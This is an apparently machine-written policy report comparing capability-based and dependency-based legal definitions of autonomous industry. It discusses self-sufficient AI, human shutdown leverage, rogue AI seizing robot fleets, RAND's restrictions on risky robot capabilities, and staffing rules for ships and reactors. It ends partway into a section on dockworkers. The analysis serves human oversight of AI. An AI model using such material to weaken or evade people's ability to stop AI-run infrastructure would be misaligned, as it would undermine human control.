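# Capability-based and dependency-based legal definitions of autonomous industry

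## Why the law would need to define autonomous industry

Autonomous industry means factories, data centres, power plants, mines and robot fleets that run with little or no human work. A law meant to keep such industry under human control has to say which facilities it covers, and legislators could define them in two ways. A capability-based definition classifies a machine or facility by what it can do, so the law covers a robot that can repair a power line even if no one uses it for that. A dependency-based definition classifies a facility by the human inputs it cannot run without, such as approvals, repairs or deliveries of parts, and the law then requires the operator to keep the facility dependent on those inputs.

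Few published proposals compare capability-based and dependency-based definitions. RAND, an American research institute, has taken a capability-based approach, recommending a ban on combinations of robot capabilities that pose excessive risks. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI made a dependency-based proposal in response to another reader's call to ban dexterous robots, suggesting that on-site human operators control them instead. Most of the evidence on how either definition would work therefore comes from laws and technical systems built for other purposes, and it applies only partly.

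### What AI infrastructure needs from people today

The worry behind such a law starts from how much machines still need people. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (a non-profit that tests AI systems), writes in a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that in every major sector of the economy, removing all the people would cut output by 100%. Combine harvesters have greatly increased what farms can produce, but they would stand idle without farm workers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that human labour has so far complemented machines, so an industry that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of workers.

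The data centres that run AI systems depend on human workers. According to Microsoft, hardware failures become common as the infrastructure grows, and fixing them the traditional way takes numerous technicians and many hours to days. Power plants and chip factories also need crews. For now, an AI system that somehow got rid of people would therefore lose its electricity and repairs.

That need may shrink. Microsoft is developing robots that handle cables and optical transceivers, the parts that link servers to fibre-optic lines. In September 2026 TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* reported trials of robots for power cycling and network connections, and said they might replace up to 80% of human work. That figure should be treated with some caution because it originated in one worker's fears, and Information Age's *Meta's robots threaten data centre jobs* describes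 it as the share of many technicians' days that such routine tasks fill "by one count". Data centres are also far more orderly workplaces than mines or storm-damaged power lines.

### Self-sufficient AI

The far end of this trend is self-sufficient AI. Cotra's post *Self-sufficient AI* (5 January 2026) describes a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure that supports them: chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots that can build and maintain it all. The set is self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human dropped dead.

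That standard is demanding. According to the Planned Obsolescence post, the AIs would have to operate robots that repair and eventually replace power equipment and buildings just to avoid powering down. To multiply, they could at first run more copies on existing hardware, but in time they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for exhausted materials and guard against hazards such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says today's systems cannot do this.

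Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI could run every part of the chain, but people still build and maintain the power plants because nobody has handed that work over. If everyone then died, the AI might fail to build and deploy enough robots in time to keep the grid running, though Cotra allows that it might find some creative way out. One industry could therefore meet the milestone while another with equally capable software did not. A law about who does the work could, in principle, preserve a need for people even after machines became able to do without them.

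Cotra expects the gap between capability and deployment to be short. She thinks AI companies, chip factories and equipment makers will race to automate once AIs can handle their own production. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, partly because the industry is not highly regulated. A law requiring human work would change that, so her forecast is better evidence of what would happen without such a law than with one.

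She also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are. Her later post divides the transition into finer stages. A sector reaches adequacy when it could still produce something without its people, parity when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people would, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. She argues that adequacy in AI research will be hard to recognise because nobody would bother to hand over the work as soon as machines could barely manage it. The same reasoning seems to apply to a power plant. If a law set its threshold at the point where people become unnecessary, an industry could cross it without anyone noticing.

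### How soon, and how many people

In her January post, Cotra forecast that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. Later in 2026, she defended the ten-year figure against Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, in an exchange published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee gave a median of 50 years. He put the chance of it happening within 20 years below 10%, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20%.

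Much of the disagreement concerns robot bodies. Lee doubts that current humanoid robots come close to matching the human hand's many touch sensors and precise movements. He says that dancing is fairly easy for a robot, while picking something up without crushing it is hard. He is equally concerned about durability and repair costs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repair after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. He points to Starship's sidewalk delivery robots, simple boxes on wheels that looked ready to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, and Lee suspects that maintenance labour and thin margins are partly why. Even after someone built a working humanoid prototype, he would expect it to take another 10 to 20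 years before there were 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable copies.

Cotra thinks robots are more likely to be held back by their AI than by their bodies, as she believes self-driving cars were. If so, better AI could make use of the thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots that manufacturers already produce. Cotra and Lee also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of that know-how, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

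Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, and Lee did not dispute this. Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people it depends on and track the count as it falls, partly because a small enough number would raise the separate danger that those people could be coerced into helping. Lee expects the number to stay high because the work is spread across many places. If a machine does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine for the remaining 1%.

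Both forecasts rest largely on judgement. Lee reasons from his reporting on robots that arrived late, and Cotra from the expectation that automation of software and of physical work will advance together. The gap between the forecasts matters less for drafting a law than its size implies, because a statute would have to classify the kind of workplace Lee expects, where specialised machines take over 95% to 99% of a job and companies hire a person for the rest, perhaps for decades. It is not obvious, for example, whether a factory where one person carries boxes of parts to the robots should count as autonomous. The forecasts do affect how much would depend on the law. If Lee is right, companies will keep people on for a long time because they are cheaper than the last few robots. If Cotra is right, that reason could disappear within about ten years, and after that people would stay only where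 a rule required it.

### A gradual handover

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, divides the growth of AI-run industry into three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones. It advises them in real time and coordinates large projects. Forethought roughly estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, fully autonomous robot factories replace human physical labour and can collectively produce more robots and factories. The third stage, nanotechnology, would come later.

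Forethought expects a gradual transition between the first two stages. As robots improved, people would do a smaller share of physical work, until they did only the tasks at which they kept a strong comparative advantage. Forethought says people may choose not to automate fully, but it expects economic incentives to push them toward full automation.

The other concern is how fast autonomous industry could grow. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Forethought tentatively estimates that with full automation and today's physical technology, the first doublings would take around a year each, and it thinks later ones could eventually take days or weeks. These estimates come from simple calculations, such as comparing the value of American factories with their yearly output, and could easily be wrong by a large factor. But if each doubling did take a year, the number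 of robots would grow eightfold while a legislature spent three years agreeing on a definition.

### Shutdown leverage

Whether industry still needs people matters because that need can give people shutdown leverage, the power to stop AI-run infrastructure, or credibly threaten to, by withholding something it needs. In biology, leverage similarly means the ability to withhold something a partner needs. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) applies this idea to people and AI in a game-theoretic model.

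In the model the two sides divide one unit of resources. The AI's independence, θ, runs from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of full productivity that the AI keeps if people receive too little to sustain their labour and institutions. Let x be the share of resources that people must receive, both to sustain that work and to be as well off as they were before AI (whichever share is larger). If the AI does not care about people at all, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when

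θ < 1 − x.

With people's help, the AI keeps at most 1 − x of the resources and uses them at full productivity, while without it the AI has all the resources but produces only θ as much per unit. If people need a fifth of the resources, for example, the arrangement fails once the AI could manage 80% of its full productivity alone. The AI's capability does not appear in this condition, but it matters because Mohseni assumes, with some argument but no proof, that independence rises with capability. In the model, people may also have leverage because they can impose costs on the AI if bargaining fails, and Mohseni assumes that those costs shrink relative to what a more capable AI can produce.

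Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, reach a related result from evolutionary theory. Copies of an AI system that share infrastructure can fail together, and people then decide which ones to restore. When AI cannot restore itself, a decline in the human population also weakens the AI population, and under the model's assumptions this keeps AI from driving humans extinct. The protection can disappear as AI systems learn to repair themselves. Both papers are theoretical, and neither tests whether a need for humans imposed by statute would have the same effect as one that arises from the limits of machines.

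People can also lose leverage while they are still needed. In Forethought's first stage, people do the physical work and AI systems direct it, so the infrastructure depends on human labour even though people may no longer make the important decisions. These workers would have leverage only if enough of them could refuse together. A shutdown would also harm people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it very hard to do so, because finance, medicine or logistics has come to rely on it. Independent fallback systems and retained human expertise would reduce that harm.

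### An invented data centre

A hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre helps to compare the two definitions. It has 200 repair robots, 40 human staff and 90 days of spare parts, and its operator must renew its operating licence every 30 days. The staffing is plausible because an analysis cited by Information Age found that AI data centres typically employ 15 to 300 workers.

Under a capability-based definition, an inspector would mainly check whether the robots can replace a failed server, rewire a power cabinet or repair one another. Under a dependency-based definition, the inspector would check whether losing the 40 staff, the deliveries of parts or the licence would stop the site, and after how long (its stopping time). If the robots can already do everything the staff do, but the operator employs the staff anyway, the first inspector would have good grounds to call the site autonomous.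 The second would find that the site does not need its staff, but might still find that it needs the licence, provided that some mechanism actually shuts the site down when the licence lapses.

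## Defining autonomy by what machines can do

A capability-based rule has five parts: the thing regulated (such as a robot, a fleet or a whole factory), a property to measure, a test for measuring it, a threshold, and a legal consequence for crossing that threshold. A statute that only required a licence for "autonomous factories" would contain just the regulated thing and the consequence, so courts and regulators would have to supply the property, test and threshold.

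No law seems to supply all five parts for autonomous industry. Export controls come closest in form, because they sort machines by measured performance. RAND's work on robots is closer in subject but gives no figures. A 2026 scenario called Plan A instead limits how many robots a country may have.

### Export controls on machine tools

The European Union keeps a list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and require official authorisation for export. Entry 2B001 covers several sorts of machine tool, including lathes with two or more axes that can move together to cut a contour. It sets thresholds for repeatability, which is how closely a machine returns to the same position when it approaches from the same direction. A lathe is covered if its repeatability is 0.9 micrometres or better along a straight axis shorter than a metre, or 1.1 micrometres or better along a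 longer one. An international standard, ISO 230-2, describes how to measure repeatability.

The buyer's plans do not affect this classification. A lathe that meets the figure is on the list even if the buyer makes watch parts, although officials may consider the buyer when they decide whether to approve the sale. The entry is therefore a capability-based definition. It is fairly easy to apply because an engineer can measure the lathe without knowing where it will go.

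The same list has an entry for robots, 2B007, but its criteria have little to do with running a factory. It covers robots that can withstand a radiation dose above 5,000 grays, or that are designed to work at altitudes above 30,000 metres or in places where munitions might explode. A robot that could maintain an entire power plant would fall outside the entry if it had none of these features. Legislators could define autonomous industry in the form of an export-control entry, but they would have to find their own property and threshold.

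Some properties make better thresholds than others because a buyer cannot match them by combining weaker machines. Two lathes that each repeat a position to within 1.8 micrometres cannot together do the work of one that repeats it to within 0.9. Computing power, by contrast, more or less adds up. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis from an American think tank, looks at the B30A, a chip that Nvidia reportedly wanted to sell to Chinese customers. The B30A reportedly had half the performance of Nvidia's flagship B300 at half the price, so a customer could get roughly the same capability for the same money by buying twice as many.

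Robots have properties of both sorts. Ten robots can replace about ten times as many servers in a day as one can, so a limit on each robot's working speed would mostly lead operators to buy more robots. Dexterity, like a lathe's precision, does not add up across machines. If a gripper is too clumsy to seat a connector, nine more like it will not help. A dexterity threshold would therefore be harder to evade by buying more robots, though an operator might still divide a delicate job among several machines that each do one part of it well.

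Crossing a threshold need not lead to a ban. According to IFP, a January 2026 US rule lets officials approve exports of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to China case by case. Under such a system, officials also have to keep track of total sales. As of January, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, which IFP equates to the computing power of about one OpenAI-sized laboratory.

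Laws can also define a capability in words, without a numerical threshold. Regulations in the Chinese city of Shenzhen define artificial intelligence as the "simulation, extension, or expansion of human intelligence" by computers, or equipment they control, that sense their surroundings, acquire knowledge and perform deduction (translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). The lack of a threshold probably does little harm in a law meant mainly to promote an industry, because a firm that falls just inside the definition has little reason to complain. A law that closed factories based on such wording would probably lead to lawsuits over borderline cases.

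### RAND's risky combination

RAND's proposals respond to the danger that an enemy state or a rogue AI could seize control of many robots at once, perhaps through a single flaw that they all share (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, 2025). In one of the report's scenarios, drones and ground vehicles attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach by carrying explosives to oil and gas tanks, while other autonomous vehicles block the highways. Vermeer and colleagues add that there might be too few skilled people to restore services afterwards if robots had taken over much of that work.

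Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine three capabilities: they can move around, handle objects dexterously, and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A single software update might be enough to put such robots under an attacker's control. Vermeer and colleagues suggest banning them in some sensitive settings and regulating them carefully elsewhere. In every setting, they would ban the production and sale of armed, generally capable, AGI-enabled robots for civilian use.

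They also discuss narrower bans, for example on large autonomous drones that could do great damage by crashing into crowds or buildings. The ban closest to a rule on autonomous industry would cover entire operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials with no people involved at any stage. They would ban such an operation only if its economic or social benefits could not justify the extreme risks, so a regulator would need to judge benefits as well as capabilities.

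Most of the proposed restrictions depend on where a robot works. A robot specialised for vacuuming floors could go into nearly any home or office, might face extra rules on a military base, and would be kept out of military command centres. Such rules have to classify pairs of robots and places. For autonomous industry, the relevant places might be power plants and chip factories, where a robot that would be harmless in a hotel could eliminate one of the last jobs people still do there.

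#### Why RAND favours specialised robots

Vermeer and colleagues take their main design principle from cybersecurity, where engineers limit the damage from a hijacked system by leaving out functions it does not need. For robots, this means choosing motors, sensors and processors for a specific task, so a robot that never has to pick anything up should have no hands. They note that a hacked Roomba, a small robot vacuum cleaner, could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. An attacker can replace the Roomba's software remotely but cannot add arms to it. A manufacturer that wanted to add a capability would have to justify it to the regulator.

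This is a good argument about hijacking, but it applies only partly to autonomous industry. Factories already contain many specialised machines. A data centre could in principle run without staff using one machine that lifts servers, another that handles cables and a third that changes batteries, even if none could do anything else. A preference for specialised robots would make losing control of any one machine less dangerous, but it would not necessarily keep people in the building. It might also steer operators toward fleets of specialised machines that a rule about individual robots would not cover.

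The emphasis on onboard computing causes a similar problem. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, describes a field split over where a robot's AI should run. The robot maker Figure runs its Helix model entirely on the robot. Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, runs its π0.7 model on a single Nvidia H100 chip off the robot, and Nvidia's DreamZero model needs two larger processors, also off the robot. A limit on onboard computing would apply to Figure's design and exempt the others, even if all three could do the same work. The distinction has some value for RAND's purpose, because defenders can cut a robot's wireless link. But a data centre's robots could take instructions by cable from the servers they repair.

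Vermeer and colleagues also list example policies for dealing with software. One would ban AGI in robot controllers, and another would allow robots to receive software updates only while at rest and wired to an authorised charging station. A third would prohibit AGI from building or downloading a robot controller without direct human authorisation and supervision. This third policy appears in a list of capability restrictions, but it works by requiring human input.

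#### Why RAND finds few "no regrets" restrictions

Vermeer and colleagues conclude that there are few, if any, "no regrets" options, meaning comprehensive restrictions on combinations of robot capabilities that would not endanger economic competitiveness. Their main reason is that the same capabilities make a robot both useful and dangerous. A mobile, dexterous robot with good judgement can look after an elderly person or repair a substation because it can do many things in places built for people, and an attacker would want it for the same reason. A threshold strict enough to exclude the dangerous robots would therefore exclude many of the most valuable ones.

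They also expect bans to be difficult to agree on and enforce, though they think early action would cost less because robot designs and standards are still easy to change. Malicious builders could ignore a ban. Legitimate companies could design robots that satisfy its wording but defeat its purpose, and inspectors might struggle to keep up with the number of robots in use.

The trade-off looks somewhat different for autonomous industry. RAND's paper concerns robots in homes, streets and offices as well as factories. A law that applied only to power plants, data centres and chip factories would not restrict most of those uses, and inspectors would have fewer places to visit. But the owners of these facilities would have the strongest reason to automate, so a narrower law might still be expensive.

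### Plan A's cap on robots

Under Plan A, no one has to decide which robots are too capable. The plan comes from *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters. They describe it as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. Rodriguez and Cox report, in notes accompanying a podcast on the plan, that the forecasters put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%.

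In the scenario, participating countries confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, where inspectors monitor it much as they monitor data centres. They also limit the growth of robot and computer-chip production to fourfold a year. In 2032 the United States may have 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100 chips. Companies need a permit for each robot and can trade permits, which sell for around $200,000.

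Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, gives two reasons for the zones. Fast growth could start another arms race. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal but grew by 150% and 100% a year, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. Unmonitored industry could also use medical technology to make biological weapons. Confining production to zones that every party can inspect lets each country see how fast the others are growing and what they are making.

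The cap is a capability-based rule, but it measures the total number of robots in a country, with a threshold of 80 million. An inspector would not have to show that any robot could repair a turbine. The drawback is that the cap limits how much autonomous industry exists and where, without requiring that it still need people. A fully autonomous factory would therefore be legal inside a zone as long as its robots had permits.

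The cap is also generous. It lets robot production quadruple every year, which means doubling every six months, so a country that made one million robots in the first year could make 64 million in the fourth. If Forethought is right that the first doublings under full automation would take about a year each, the cap would not slow robot production at first, though in the scenario demand is strong enough to make permits scarce. Rodriguez and Cox describe the limit as one doubling a year, enforced by trading compute permits. They may mean a different quantity, such as economic output, and a treaty would have to specify which quantity it limits.

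#### What counts as a robot

The parties must agree on what a robot is before anyone can count 80 million of them, and they would probably disagree. Each government would want a definition that excluded the machines it had most of or planned to build next. According to *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), a press release from the industry group International Federation of Robotics (IFR), Chinese manufacturers operate about 2 million industrial robots, roughly 4.5 times as many as second-ranked Japan. China would therefore have reason to exempt older robot arms that repeat a fixed movement, and the United States would have reason to count them.

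Existing counts already use the word "robot" in different ways. IFR's figure covers industrial robots in manufacturing. *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Japan's government is aiming for 10 million AI-powered robots across 18 sectors. Vermeer and colleagues include self-driving cars, drones and household robots. If self-driving cars counted toward Plan A's cap of 80 million, Americans could use up a large share of it by replacing their current cars.

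The European export list already provides a legal definition of a robot: a multifunctional manipulator that users can reprogram and that has at least three servo-devices, the motors and controls that position its joints. This would exclude cars, but it would also exclude single-purpose machines, so a factory full of them might count as having no robots. The definition also doesn't say whether a machine with four arms on one base is one robot or four, so a $200,000 permit for each robot would encourage manufacturers to put as many arms as possible on every base.

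Negotiators could instead count something harder to disguise. Plan A does this for computing by measuring chips in H100 equivalents. Astral Codex Ten explains that few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, and reports the plan's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Robots have no equally good unit. Counting total motor power would equate a crane with many humanoids, and counting joints would give a toy hand the same weight as a surgical one. Motors and gears also come from many more suppliers than advanced chips.

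### A model clause

The clause below, drafted for this report as an illustration, is meant to be more precise. It bars robots that can repair robots, because once machines can maintain one another, an operator can start to do without human mechanics. Its numbers are placeholders.

> 1. No person may sell a robot-repairing robot or operate one at an industrial site.
> 2. A robot-repairing robot is a robot that can return a broken robot to working order without human help.
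> 3. An inspector shall test a robot in ten trials. In each trial the inspector shall give the robot being tested ordinary tools and parts, a broken robot with a fault drawn at random from a published list, and eight hours. A robot that completes at least five repairs is a robot-repairing robot.

The definition has all five parts: the regulated thing is a single robot, the property is the ability to repair another robot, the test is ten repair trials, the threshold is five successes, and the consequence is a ban on sale and industrial use. Ten trials are a rough but usable test. If the trials are independent, a robot that can complete 70% of such repairs has about a 95% chance of meeting the threshold, and one that can complete 30% has about a 15% chance of meeting it by luck.

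#### The example data centre

Suppose first that the data centre's 200 robots repair servers and its 40 staff repair the robots. The robots fail the trials, so the site is legal. It would still be legal if the operator cut the staff to four, provided they could keep up with the robot repairs. The clause protects only one kind of human work.

If a software update then let the robots complete six repairs out of ten, all 200 would immediately become illegal, even though staff still did every robot repair and the operator had no plans to change that. Hiring more mechanics would not make the robots legal, and neither would the site's need for spare parts and a licence. The operator would have to remove the update or shut the robots down.

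The result also depends on the robots being repaired. A simple arm that can swap a module might fail every trial on today's robots, then pass once a manufacturer redesigns them with snap-in joints and batteries. The arm would become illegal even though only the other product had changed. Manufacturers might respond by making robots hard to repair, for instance by gluing their casings shut, and operators would then throw broken robots away and order new ones. If an automated factory supplied the replacements, the whole chain could run without human mechanics or robots that repair other robots.

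#### A fleet of narrow machines

The operator could replace its general robots with four kinds of machine. One opens a broken robot's casing, a second removes the failed part, a third fits the replacement, and a fourth closes the casing and checks the result. None can finish a repair alone, so each fails every trial. But if each gets its own step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the fleet completes about 66% of repairs.

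The obvious amendment is to test "a robot or group of robots". At any one site, inspectors could test all the robots together instead of trying every combination, because if a smaller group can do the repair, the whole fleet normally can too. The sales ban would be harder to apply, because the company that sells the casing-opener does not know what other machines the buyer owns, and a casing-opener has plenty of innocent uses. In practice, the amended clause would have to regulate facilities and would lose most of its control over products.

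A capability-based test would also need to define which machines and facilities it covers. An operator could send broken robots to another company's automated workshop and truthfully report that its own fleet could not repair them. Extending the test to suppliers would close that gap, but each extension would shift the inspection further from the robots to their supply chain.

#### A general robot without the software

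The last case is a humanoid robot with good hands that a company sells without repair software. On the day of sale it fails all ten trials. A week later the buyer installs another company's repair program, or connects the robot to a model on the buyer's own servers, and the robot passes. Repair was a latent capability, present in the hardware but unavailable until someone added the software.

One remedy would be to test every robot with the best software on the market. But the result could change whenever the software improved, so a legal robot could become illegal without any change to its hardware, which would make it hard for manufacturers to plan. Another remedy would be to test the hardware separately by having a skilled person operate the robot by remote control. If the person can complete the repairs using the robot's cameras and hands, the robot lacks only the software to repair other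 robots.

The remote-control test would give a more stable answer, but it would probably classify many robots as capable, including ones that buyers wanted for warehouses or care homes. Legislators would face the trade-off that Vermeer and colleagues describe if they banned all of these robots. They could instead require a licence, as export controls do, and let buyers have the hardware on conditions. Much would depend on those conditions, such as whether a person must approve the installation of repair software.

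## Defining autonomy by what machines need from people

Under a dependency-based rule, the data centre could buy any robot on the market and install any repair software. The legal test would be what happens to the site when people stop contributing to it. The reader's proposal in Understanding AI, that on-site human operators control dexterous robots, is a rule of this sort, but its one sentence doesn't specify how closely operators must control the robots. An operator might steer one robot's every movement or monitor 500 robots on a screen. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the robots must stop if the operator goes home.

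### The parts of a dependency-based rule

A statute would first have to specify which approval, repair, supply or presence must come from a person. It would also have to say who may provide it, since a public official and a company's own night-shift workers would use the power to withhold it very differently. Finally, it would have to say whether those people may refuse, because a technician who would lose her job for refusing has little control over the site, even though she supplies a required input.

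The other two parts concern the site. One is the stopping time, which could be seconds for an electronic approval or years for the skills of a retiring workforce. The other is whether anything can replace the input, such as a machine, a stockpile or a different person. Under the full definition, a site depends on an input with stopping time *T* if it stops within *T* once every permitted supplier withholds the input, whatever its machines and other suppliers do in the meantime.

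A site is easier for people to stop when it needs more inputs from them, but harder when each input has more suppliers. If a site needs both repairs and fresh parts, people can stop it by withholding either. But if either the staff or an outside contractor can do the repairs, both have to refuse for repairs to be withheld.

Legislators could write such a rule in two ways. *A Path Dependent Approach for Characterizing the Legal Governance of Autonomous Systems* (Borson and Xu, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive standards, which dictate the means, from performance-based standards, which set an outcome and leave the means open. A requirement that a data centre employ 40 people is prescriptive, and an inspector can check it by counting employees. A performance-based rule could instead require the data centre to stop within two weeks of losing its people. This is harder to check, but an operator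 could not satisfy it by employing 40 people the site did not need.

### Presence, intervention and necessity

Laws about people and machines often mix up three requirements: that a person be present, that a person be able to intervene, and that the machine run only if a person acts. For a train, a law might require a driver in the cab (presence), an emergency brake that the driver can pull (intervention), or a dead man's pedal that the driver must keep pressing for the train to run (necessity). Of these, only the pedal stops the train if the driver faints.

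Only necessity is strictly a dependency. Presence and intervention can still be valuable, because people on site notice faults and can act on them. But an intervention requirement protects people only while the stop control works and someone is willing and able to use it. Under a necessity requirement, people can stop the machine by doing nothing. This also causes accidental stops, because releasing the pedal stops the machine whether the driver has fainted or only shifted his foot.

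A presence requirement can also halt a site if the operator obeys the law and shuts it down when the staff leave. This offers little protection if the operator, or the AI running the site, is the party that people are trying to stop. A useful question for each rule below is therefore whether the ship, reactor or crane would physically stop if the people left and nobody enforced the law.

### Crews on autonomous ships

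A cargo ship has a minimum safe manning document, which specifies the crew it must have. Knowt's *Principles of Minimum Safe Manning (A.1047(27))*, a set of study notes on the international guidelines, lists the level of automation as one factor in determining the size of that crew. The required crew can therefore shrink as the machinery improves. This makes sense for safety, but a law meant to preserve a need for people could not let automation reduce the number required.

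The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet binding. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, which would enter into force in January 2032, according to its *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Fully crewless ships are still rare, though one, the *Zhi Fei*, has made a fully autonomous container voyage from end to end, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026).

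IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines an autonomous ship as one that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction". This definition is capability-based but sets no threshold. The code also imposes all three kinds of human requirement on the ships it covers.

The provisions on human presence are loose. Each ship needs a manning document, and so does any remote operations centre that controls it. One human master must be responsible for the ship at all times, but the master can work from an office ashore if nobody is aboard. The provisions on intervention are stricter. Crew and remote operators should always be able and prepared to take over from the autonomous functions. The navigation system's override should be simple, work immediately and be independent of that system.

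Under the provision that comes closest to making a person necessary, an autonomous navigation system should be unable to use or modify a voyage plan without the master's approval. If the software enforces this, a master can keep a ship in port by refusing. But once the master has approved a plan, the ship may need nothing more from anyone until it arrives, so the stopping time on a 30-day crossing could be a month. Governments can also agree to waive the chapter that contains this provision.

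If everyone in the remote centre walked out mid-voyage, the code's provisions on connectivity would not require the ship to stop. They say that a ship should respond to a lost connection, if necessary by entering a fallback state, a mode planned in advance to keep it safe until normal operation resumes. But an empty office with a working data link is not a lost connection, and even a fallback state may mean continuing at reduced performance. There is good reason not to require a stop, since a large ship that halts in a busy strait endangers everyone nearby. A factory is usually easier to stop safely, so the code's caution about stopping applies less to factories.

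### Operators at nuclear reactors

In 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a presence requirement for power reactors. According to NRC guidance, the rule requires a minimum number of licensed operators on shift at all times to respond to normal and emergency conditions. A separate NRC rule forbids plants to let anyone but a licensed operator move the controls, which limits who may supply an input. Neither rule makes the reactor stop when the input is missing, since a reactor at steady power can run for some time with nobody touching the controls.

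NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) alerted the industry to several instances in which control rooms had fewer people than the staffing rule required. A reactor's automatic protection system responds to conditions such as temperature and pressure but does not monitor staffing, so a person has to notice a shortage and act on it.

US rules for advanced reactors come closer to a dependency-based definition. *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (eCFR, 2026) sets out Part 53, an optional licensing route published in March 2026. Part 53 classifies plants by whether their safety depends on human action. A plant that can handle accidents without people is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility", and every other plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility".

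To enter the self-reliant class, a design must meet the five criteria in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026):

1. It meets the safety standards without relying on human action to limit the effects of an accident.
2. Risk assessments confirm this for the accidents analysed.
3. An analysis of how the plant divides tasks between people and machines shows that no safety function relies on human action.
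4. The safety features still work after any credible human error, and no credible equipment failure leaves them needing manual operation.
5. No important human action is needed as a backup layer of defence.

This is a detailed legal test of whether a facility needs people, and legislators could borrow its structure. A plant counts as dependent unless its owner proves otherwise. The fourth criterion is particularly useful because it covers equipment failures as well as normal operation. A data centre that normally ran without people but needed a technician whenever a cooling pump failed would count as dependent under a test like this.

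Part 53 encourages independence, however. According to CustomsMobile's *Operational objectives* (2026), a reprint of the regulations, operators at an interaction-dependent plant need individual licences that expire after six years, whereas a general licence at a self-reliant plant covers anyone whose job may involve moving the controls, though the plant must still train and examine them. The owner of a self-reliant plant must also ensure that its design continues to meet the five criteria, which keeps the plant independent of human action. A law on autonomous industry would instead require sites to stay dependent on people. Owners would want to exaggerate that dependence, and regulators would have to reverse the burden of proof.

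Part 53 also measures whether a reactor needs people to keep it safe, not whether it needs them to keep it running. If the operators of an interaction-dependent reactor left, it might go on generating electricity until something broke, and then nobody would be there to control the accident. Copying this idea into a law on factories could produce sites that become dangerous without people but do not stop. Workers at such a site would have some leverage, but they could use it only by putting the neighbours at risk.

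A self-reliant plant must still have staff who monitor the reactor continually and can start a shutdown immediately from wherever they are. But eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) allows the plant to adjust its output automatically to follow demand, with only an automated control system to block unsafe requests. If everyone left, the reactor should remain safe, and these rules would not make it stop, but it would eventually run out of fuel. Many existing reactors refuel every 18 to 24 months, so it could run for more than a year, and a design that refuels while running might last longer.

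Borson and Xu argue that regulators fit autonomous systems into each industry's existing rules, so that self-driving cars, for example, face rules written for cars. This may help explain why the ship and reactor rules turned out so differently. If they are right, a law that left autonomous power plants and factories to their usual regulators would inherit staffing rules written to prevent accidents. Those rules mostly require people to be present and to intervene, and regulators tend to relax them as machines become more reliable.

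### The dockworkers' contract

US dockworkers have bargained over how much machines may do without people. On 1 October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association stopped work at ports from Maine to Texas. They went back after three days, when the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years. The two sides did not settle the automation dispute until January 2025, when they reached a full agreement. Members ratified it in February, and it runs until September 2030.

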